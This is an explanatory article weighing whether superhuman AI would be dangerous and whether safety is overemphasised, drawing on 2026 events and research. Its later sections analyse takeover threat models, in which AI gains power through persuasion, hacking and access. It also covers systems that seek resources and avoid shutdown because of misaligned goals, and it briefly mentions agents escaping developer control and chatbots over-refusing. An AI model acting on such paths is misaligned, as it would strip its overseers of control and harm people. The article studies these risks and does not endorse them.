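# Would AI that surpasses human intelligence be dangerous, and is safety overemphasised?

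## What is being disputed?

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human intelligence would endanger people is a question in computer science, philosophy and public policy. Mathematicians raised it in the middle of the twentieth century, and it became a subject of everyday political argument in September 2026. People disagree about how capable the machines will become, what such machines would do, and whether the AI field already puts too much effort into safety.

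Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom uses the word this way in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026). Amadori, Behrens and colleagues point out in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026) that some experts set a higher threshold, the combined intelligence of humanity.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, and its definition is less settled. Amadori and colleagues apply the term to systems that can automate most of the tasks people do. Others compare machines with the average person, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of a machine that can replace a "median" human. In a sceptical 2026 essay, the British magazine Prospect objects that this counts only the abilities that engineers can measure and companies can sell, so it leaves out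 empathy and fails to describe human intelligence. Because the term is defined so loosely, two people can agree about everything the machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Rafizadeh, a political scientist writing in Arab News in September 2026, gives the example of an AI asked to help cure a disease. An aligned system works on the cure without taking dangerous shortcuts or harming bystanders. A system could fail this test without malice, by pursuing its goal with no regard for the other things people care about.

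An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Amadori and colleagues also use the heading "extinction doctrine" for scenarios in which people survive but civilisation collapses, or in which machines hold people in permanent subjection.

### Four separate claims

Public argument on the subject tends to run four claims together:

1. AI will surpass people.
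2. If it does, it will be dangerous.
3. Being surpassed matters even if nobody comes to harm.
4. Safety gets too much of the AI field's attention.

These claims are a forecast, a conditional, a judgement of value and a complaint about priorities. They need different kinds of evidence, and people hold them in almost any combination.

Take someone who expects superintelligence and welcomes it. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who described such a machine in the 1960s, wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", a line that readers can find on the quotation site organism.earth. A harder-edged version exists today. Amadori and colleagues call it the "dominance doctrine": superintelligence may be only a few years off, its builders will be able to control it, and the first country to have it will be able to overpower all the others. People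 who hold this view worry mainly about who gets there first. They accept that a superintelligence outside human control could outmanoeuvre any attempt to rein it in, so their quarrel with those who fear extinction comes down to whether anyone will solve alignment in time. (Amadori and colleagues are not neutral here. They work at Conjecture and at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.)

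According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that AI need not surpass humans in every field to be dangerous, only in enough of them. On that view, doubting that a machine will ever match human judgement or empathy is not enough reason to feel safe.

Others think superintelligence is remote or fanciful but still want strict rules. One is Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London. In the Prospect essay he calls the extinction scenario a "future fantasy" and complains that it draws effort away from "governing the technology in front of us". Haggstrom divides critics of AI into those who find it dangerous because it is too stupid and those who find it dangerous because it is becoming too smart. The first group point to biased decisions about loans and job applicants, or to chatbots that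 state falsehoods fluently, and often dismiss the systems as "stochastic parrots". Both groups tend to distrust the leading companies and favour far-reaching regulation.

Haggstrom fears that AI is becoming too smart. He criticises those who do not share this fear because, he writes, more often than not they offer no argument that AI's limits will last. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on such limits, but it does not answer Stilgoe's point about where power lies now, which would hold even if AI kept improving.

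Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much or nearly all human work without any catastrophe. In the most extreme version, people take part in the economy only as owners and consumers. Some adherents look forward to this and others dread it. Since they agree that humans will not go extinct, much of their disagreement is about how good life would then be. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a related worry that does not depend on AI surpassing humans. In her book *The AI Mirror*, which Prospect discusses, she argues that people who learn to think of themselves as machines will come to think of themselves as faulty ones.

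A single risk estimate may not show which of the claims a person rejects. In a list of expert estimates that Amadori and colleagues reproduce from Wikipedia, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0 per cent. Someone could reach that figure by thinking that superintelligence will not come, or that it will come and do as it is told, and these two positions need quite different replies.

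### Three meanings of "safety"

The complaint that safety gets too much attention has the same trouble, because "safety" covers three activities.

One kind of safety is the prevention of catastrophe. It includes research on alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, and decisions to hold a model back. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted security firms because, as Haggstrom recounts, the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. People who say this kind of safety gets too much attention are usually making Stilgoe's distraction argument, that talk of extinction uses up attention and that rules written for imaginary machines leave real ones unregulated.

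Safety can also mean reducing the harm AI already does, such as bias, disinformation, the use of artists' and writers' work without permission, and the loss of jobs. People more worried about superhuman AI say these harms are overemphasised, and each camp accuses the other of distracting the public. Haggstrom does not dismiss these concerns, but he expects some of the faults, such as fluent falsehoods, to fade as the systems improve. He also thinks that critics who keep stressing AI's incompetence make it harder for the public to see a larger danger coming.

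For many ordinary users, "safety" means a chatbot refusing to answer. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the models sometimes decline harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets a lecture may well conclude that the industry is obsessed with safety. That complaint is about usefulness, or perhaps censorship, not about funding for alignment research. The issues are easy to confuse because some refusals do guard against catastrophe, such as declining to explain how to grow a pathogen, and others limit present harms, such as declining to write racial abuse. But whether chatbots refuse too much and whether governments worry too much about extinction are separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

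### From Good's machine to the 2023 statement

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are much older than computers. Prospect traces them from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" for its rebellious workers. In the mid-twentieth century, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, pioneers of computing and of the theory of control, took the possibility seriously. The argument people still discuss comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

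Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later dispute is about that proviso. The sentence is also quoted without it, as on organism.earth.

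For decades few computer scientists followed this up. Haggstrom attributes this to a reluctance to speculate and a general impression that such machines were very far off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the problem, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could be very hard to control, and that its builders would need a solution before they switched it on.

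In early 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Elon Musk and many others, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on AI experiments. No pause followed. A one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 has had a more lasting influence. Signed by a group of scientists and executives, it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta", according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the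 forum LessWrong.

The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. The statement didn't commit signatories to a date, probability or policy, so a researcher who wanted to halt AI development could sign alongside an executive who meant to speed it up. It does show that by 2023 some of the most cited scientists in the field and some of the people running its largest laboratories shared the fear of extinction.

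### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

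Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) makes clear that this was his own estimate, not Anthropic's. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (International Business Times Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, 2026).

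Both men were talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure; Hubinger called the present risk low. His figure therefore combines the first two of the four claims. If extinction could come only from a superintelligence, the chance of extinction within a decade is the chance that one arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A person who thinks arrival is 20 per cent likely and extinction after arrival 50 per cent likely gets 10 per cent. A person who puts arrival at 80 per cent and extinction after it at 12.5 per cent also gets 10 per cent, but the two would want very different things from a government.

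Another dispute is how much weight Coxon's testimony deserves. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he did not stand to profit from talking up the company. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. The Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, in *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026), reports that Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, replied that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that the alarm was heartfelt but sees an organised campaign behind it, run by a network that Coxon had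 belonged to before he joined either company.

Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the thread in advance and revised it several times with a friend, and by his account he asked about ten people to share it. This preparation doesn't affect whether superintelligence would be dangerous. His post is good evidence of what researchers at these companies say to one another, and Hubinger's reply makes that evidence much stronger, but the post contains no new argument about the danger itself.

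Coxon's resignation drew far more public attention than earlier ones had. William Saunders told a United States Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions about AGI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril". Coxon's thread had more than 170 million views within about a week. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* (2026) offers two reasons: there had been news all summer of AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, getting out of their developers' control, and many Americans were already angry about data centres. Celebrities drew further attention to the resignation. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned it on Instagram, and reporters asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

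Politicians joined in quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and within days the heads of the leading companies were themselves talking about slowing down. Prospect blames credulous reporting, arguing that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. That is partly right, but it does not explain why the same journalists had paid so little attention to Saunders and Sharma.

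The polls suggest that the worry was not new. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026). By September 2026 the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals and was 44 per cent among conservatives. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

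## Could AI surpass people, and would that give it power over them?

AI already outperforms people at some kinds of thinking, such as playing chess and predicting the shapes of proteins. A superintelligence would have to outperform them at nearly all kinds, and people disagree about whether anyone is close to building one. Even if someone does, it would not necessarily have power over people, just as a brilliant adviser locked in a room has very little power.

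### What the measurements show

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025.

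At that pace, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours, a working month, in a little over a year. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear whether the trend has held since the spring. A 50% success rate is also far too low for an employer to depend on.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its test ARC-AGI-3 so that memorised knowledge would be of little use. A player enters a small game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day with different supporting software, which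 included features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its memory. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, though the higher one may better indicate what a customer can get out of the system.

AI can now solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

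Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so the figure deserves some caution. Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

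That failure fits a pattern in which models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can mark the answer. Tests of AI also nearly always need answers that somebody can mark, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well models do work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as choosing which question deserves a year of research.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, is either a negative even integer or lies on a single line in the complex plane. If the conjecture is true, the number of primes below x never differs from a known smooth estimate by much more than the square root of x. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its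 *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), calls it the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems for which it offers a million dollars each.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The proof ran to 17 million lines. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

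No one could read that, but outsiders checked it within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) This required four checks. To ensure that the hypothesis was stated properly, they relied on a version that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. Dozens of people reported that the code compiled. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is sound.

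Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks, so the result doesn't rest on Anthropic's word. If it did, the company's stock market flotation that same week would be a good reason for suspicion. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 76,000 lines, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on the site Techno-Science. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors. Both versions also prove a generalised hypothesis about a wider family of functions. By 30 November nobody had documented a serious error, according to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on the Czech site Root.cz.

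The proof has passed every computer check, but mathematicians do not understand it. Rubinstein's explanation for human readers had reached 265 pages by late November, with several intermediate results still to be proved in readable form. AI wrote much of two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. The figure of 250,000 pages repeated in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* was a joke by Alpöge, who has apologised for it. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years,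 as IBTimes Australia explained in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits both him and Claude. Alpöge, a first-rate mathematician, chose the direction. He saw that two ideas might combine, since they had already worked together in a simpler "toy" setting, and he steered the work towards a situation that resembled it. Claude did most of the rest, and Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of steps that left him in awe. His timeline covers about six weeks, from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished argument on 16 November.

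Hardly anyone had expected it. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, had suggested in October that a solution would not come before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in about 2035. Claude itself put the odds of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 per cent when someone asked. Forecasters can also expect progress too soon. Within days, the odds on a betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the Clay problems, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz, who himself expects rapid progress, called that an overreaction.

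Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, sees the proof as an early warning of danger. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerous capability, so a sceptic can't suspect, as with earlier results, that AI was just solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Yudkowsky also expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Many mathematicians were less impressed. Tao said that they had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the work, and Eugenia Cheng compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling that mountaineering. These may be good objections to a way of doing mathematics, but they don't reassure someone worried about what machines can do, because AI still produced the proof.

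### Driving, cats and a child's eyes

Elon Musk greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November, in a post reproduced by NDTV (2026), that there is still no "level-5" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person could without human help. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the companies have billions of hours of recordings. He also said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

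Other users objected that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers more safely than human drivers would. LeCun could accept the first objection, because he has argued for years that machines lack this early training. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared the data a child takes in with the data used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A large language model of the time had trained on about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child had therefore seen about fifty times as much data as the model, although a person would need over a hundred thousand years to read the model's training text.

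The factor of fifty depends heavily on its assumptions. In later talks LeCun cut his estimate for the optic nerves by a factor of ten and used a bigger model for the comparison, and the two totals came out about equal, near 10¹⁴ bytes. People blind from birth also grow up intelligent on much less data. His argument about the kind of data still holds. Text leaves out most of what a toddler knows about objects, weight and balance, and a system that learns mainly from text will be poor at anything that depends on such knowledge. The state of robotics supports this. But this is an objection to one method of building AI, and LeCun left Meta to found a company that uses a different one. If he succeeds, the worry about superintelligence will apply to systems built that way.

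Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, rejects the idea of superintelligence, which he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, is "a science-fiction term". He finds no step credible in the reasoning he attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, which is that we have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce it in silicon, can copy it as often as we like, and will get exponential growth by pooling what the copies learn. He is right to doubt the first step, since neuroscientists do not know how the brain learns, but the argument doesn't need it. A machine may not have to learn the way a brain does, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. The copying step is true of any software. Whether many copies would produce exponential growth is an open question, but Jordan dismisses it in the interview without giving an argument.

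In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written in September just after Coxon's resignation, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He is right that nobody has a blueprint. That would settle the matter in most kinds of engineering, but it settles less here, because developers train models without designing each ability and often find out what a model can do only after training it. Nobody had a blueprint for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either. One reader replied under the essay that models had gone from under 2 per cent to a complete solution of ARC-AGI-3 within months. That overstates the gain in the like-for-like score, though the score did rise. Another reader answered that such benchmarks are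 "well-containerized knowledge checks".

Recent results have made two older sceptical claims untenable: that language models only recombine what people have already worked out, and that they cannot do hard reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Sceptical claims about bodies, learning from little experience, and work that nobody can mark automatically still stand. Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI beats people in some fields while struggling with tasks they find easy. NDTV reports that he nevertheless told an audience in October that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months off. Anyone who believes this has to think that progress in AI's strong areas will soon fix its weak ones, most commonly because they expect AI to make those improvements itself.

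### AI that improves AI

Good's intelligence explosion depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Newport calls this a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, but the idea's age is not evidence against it. One can state precisely what determines whether the process would run away.

Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but if AIs do the research, the researchers also get better. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which happens faster. Suppose AI does all the research, works at a speed proportional to its ability, and has an ability equal to the total research effort so far raised to some power k. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(1/k − 1) times as long as the one before.

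- If k is 2, that factor is about 0.71. When the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes eight and a half and the third takes six. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into three and a half years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process.
- If k is 1, every doubling takes twelve months. Ability grows exponentially but there is no explosion.
- If k is ½, the doublings take one year, two years, four years and so on, and the process peters out.

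The philosopher David Thorstad argues, in effect, for a low k. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) he points out that good ideas generally get harder to find. His best-known example, from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is computer chips. To keep doubling the density of transistors on schedule, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady, linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. He thinks that predicting decades' worth of growth at an accelerating rate requires very strong evidence, which the people predicting it have not supplied.

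The chip example can also support the other side. While the number of researchers rose 18-fold, density rose more than a millionfold. If researchers had become more productive in proportion to density, progress would have accelerated sharply. It did not, because making chips denser did not make engineers correspondingly better at their work. Thorstad's remark about linear gains matters more, because it concerns how much ability a given advance adds, and there is no agreed unit of ability. A model's chess rating may rise linearly while its time horizon grows exponentially.

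The effect of bottlenecks is easier to quantify. On the generous assumptions that Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is a share of working time and that Claude finishes its part instantly, the remaining 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so the whole effort goes only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Acceleration from this source would therefore be hard to see at first and become obvious only when the last human tasks were disappearing. Computing power is another bottleneck, because researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes time on scarce chips however clever the idea is.

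The evidence so far is compatible with both outcomes. Time horizons have been doubling faster than they used to, as believers in the loop would predict, but companies have also been spending far more on chips and staff, and nobody has separated the two effects. If Yudkowsky is right that AI gets very good at whatever it can test, AI research is a likely area for it to excel in, because trained models can be scored. But the papers that Kirgis and colleagues gave to their agents suggest that a good part of research can't be scored this way.

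### From intelligence to power

The argument that AI would gain power over people if it surpassed them begins with ordinary advantages and does not require a single machine of unlimited genius. An AI that works fifty times as fast as a person gets through a working year in a week. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, but a developer that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies start with the same knowledge and can exchange messages faster than any human organisation, although they will also share the same blind spots.

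AI already has some of the skills that would turn these advantages into influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Mythos Preview showed that AI can also hack. With money, access to other people's machines and the help of people it has persuaded, an AI could act in the world without a body.

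Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, thinks that arguments of this kind overstate the importance of intelligence. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, writes an agent's real-world competence as IKC + KC + C. I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the set of actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect intelligence but only 0.1 of both knowledge and control scores 0.12. An agent with little intelligence or knowledge but full control, such as a fool with launch authority, scores more than 1. The locked-up adviser has no control and so scores zero, because every term includes C.

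The formula is only a sketch, and it describes a single moment. A clever adviser may talk the guard into opening the door, and then C is no longer zero. Luuk allows for this by setting out the conditions for a rapid takeover. The machine must have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, and misuse the result. These conditions could hold if someone has already built a system capable of catastrophe and protected it with only a narrow barrier of permission. They could also hold if everything the machine needs is digital, so that it can learn and seize control quickly. If it has to invent something physical, such as a new weapon, Luuk expects the conditions to fail, because experiments take time.

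Luuk makes this precise with a simple model of discovery. At each step an agent picks one idea to test. With probability β, its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the share of ideas that are good. Its chance of success at each step is therefore β + (1 − β)r. Compare a superintelligence with a β of 0.9 to an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1. If one idea in ten is good, the superintelligence succeeds 91% of the time and the ordinary agent 19%, so the superintelligence is about 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times, the ratio of the two intelligences. Each test takes equally long for both agents. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when they were fast,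 as in software.

The ceiling of nine follows partly from how Luuk set the model up. His agent tests one idea at a time, whereas a thousand copies with a thousand laboratories could test a thousand at once. Intelligence also cannot shorten a test in this model, although good scientists are often good because they think of quicker experiments. The gap between slow and fast tests is a more robust result. It suggests that a machine would gain power fastest through computer networks and slowest through new physical technology, and Luuk says that his reassurance is weakest for purely digital domains. When he made the agent wait for permission at certain points, its advantage over the ordinary agent in the digital setting fell from 8.6 to 2.8.

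### Does an AI need to be all-powerful?

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, makes a related argument in his essay *2023*. He believes that even a misaligned AI with no safeguards to stop it would fail to take over the world, because too many of the steps need capital or involve complex systems nobody can predict. The only way to learn what some systems will do is to let them run. In weather forecasting, for example, if small errors double every two days, a thousandfold improvement in the measurements, or about ten halvings of the error, adds only about twenty days of useful prediction. Economies and wars may be even harder to predict. Much knowledge is also tacit, like a machinist's feel for a particular lathe, or scattered among millions of people who each know a little about their own circumstances. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point against central planners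 in 1945, and an AI that had read every book would still lack that knowledge.

This is a good argument against the idea that a superintelligence could work out a flawless plan just by thinking and then carry it out, but a much weaker one for the idea that people are safe. People can't predict the weather or the economy either, and an AI only has to do better than its opponents to win a contest. People have driven many species to extinction without being able to forecast an ecosystem. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he knew almost nothing about the politics of the Aztec Empire, so he relied on interpreters and on allies with their own grievances, and the empire fell within about two years. An AI could similarly get dispersed knowledge by hiring or persuading the people who have it. Ball also expects AI to become embedded in much of America's critical infrastructure, in which case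 people would give it much of this knowledge so that it could do its work.

Still, the reply is weaker than it seems, because the AI's opponents would not be unaided individuals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress that people have always used tools to add to their abilities, and that a fair comparison sets an AI against humans who have AI of their own. Whether those humans would win depends on whether they can trust their AI, which is again the problem of alignment.

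### Access, adoption and electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that a very capable system with little access has little power, and that people decide how much access to give it. They also expect people to give that access slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them, and hospitals or power stations have further reasons to be careful. If adoption takes decades, people have time to notice mistakes and tighten controls.

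Part of this argument now looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donations that Hackenburg and colleagues recorded make that prediction look doubtful, though they are not a clean test, since giving to charity does not usually harm the donor. AI laboratories, where adoption matters most for recursive self-improvement, have also adopted AI fastest. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That change took little more than a year, whereas a hospital may well need twenty to reorganise itself around AI.

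Their main point still holds, because it is partly advice. People decide how much access to give an AI, and they can give it less. Luuk reaches the same conclusion from his simulations, and it holds even for someone who expects superintelligence soon. But an agent's usefulness is roughly proportional to its access. A company that lets its agents read email, spend money and change code will get more out of them than a cautious rival, so owners have a commercial reason to remove the limits that would keep a capable machine weak.

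AI also depends on people to build and maintain its hardware. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and a steady supply of replacement parts, and the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories with suppliers on several continents. If an AI killed everyone this year, its hardware would soon stop working. LeCun's complaint about robots therefore matters more here than in the argument about intelligence, because a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't reliably repair an electrical transformer still needs electricians. Until robots can do such work, an AI that tried to keep itself running would have a strong reason to keep people alive. The arrival of capable robots would therefore be a more important warning sign than further progress in mathematics.

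However, an AI that depends on people could still have power over them, as kings had power over the farmers who fed them. If an AI ran the payment systems, or a government relied on its advice, it might have a lot of influence over people who could in principle switch it off, because doing so would be too disruptive. An AI could have this kind of power without controlling any robots, and the power would grow as people lost the ability to do more tasks themselves.

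## Why would a smarter machine act against people?

An AI that had power over people would still need a reason to use it against them. In films the reason is usually hatred or ambition. The argument that worries researchers needs neither. It has four premises:

- Capable AI systems will pursue goals.
- Intelligence does not determine what those goals are.
- Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
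- Training may not give a system the goals its developers intended.

If all four premises are true, a machine could harm people simply because they were in its way or were using something it needed. Farmers who clear a forest harm the animals in it without disliking them. Someone who rejects any one premise can accept the other three and not be worried by this argument.

### Intelligence and goals

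The main reason to expect AI to pursue goals is commercial. A company would rather tell a system to increase sales than work out every step itself, and a system that can follow such an instruction has to choose its own steps. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists two more reasons that people give. Training might produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends to, and a system with conflicting preferences has some reason to make itself more consistent.

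The second premise is that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. A machine could be brilliant at planning and want only to make paperclips. Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then do it. But even if there are moral truths, a being could know them without caring about them, as a con artist may know that fraud is wrong and still commit it.

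The thesis is probably true, but it shows only that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, not that one is likely. Today's models learn their abilities and their habits from the same human writing, so in practice the two may be hard to separate. Still, the thesis does rule out the idea that a machine will become kind just by becoming clever.

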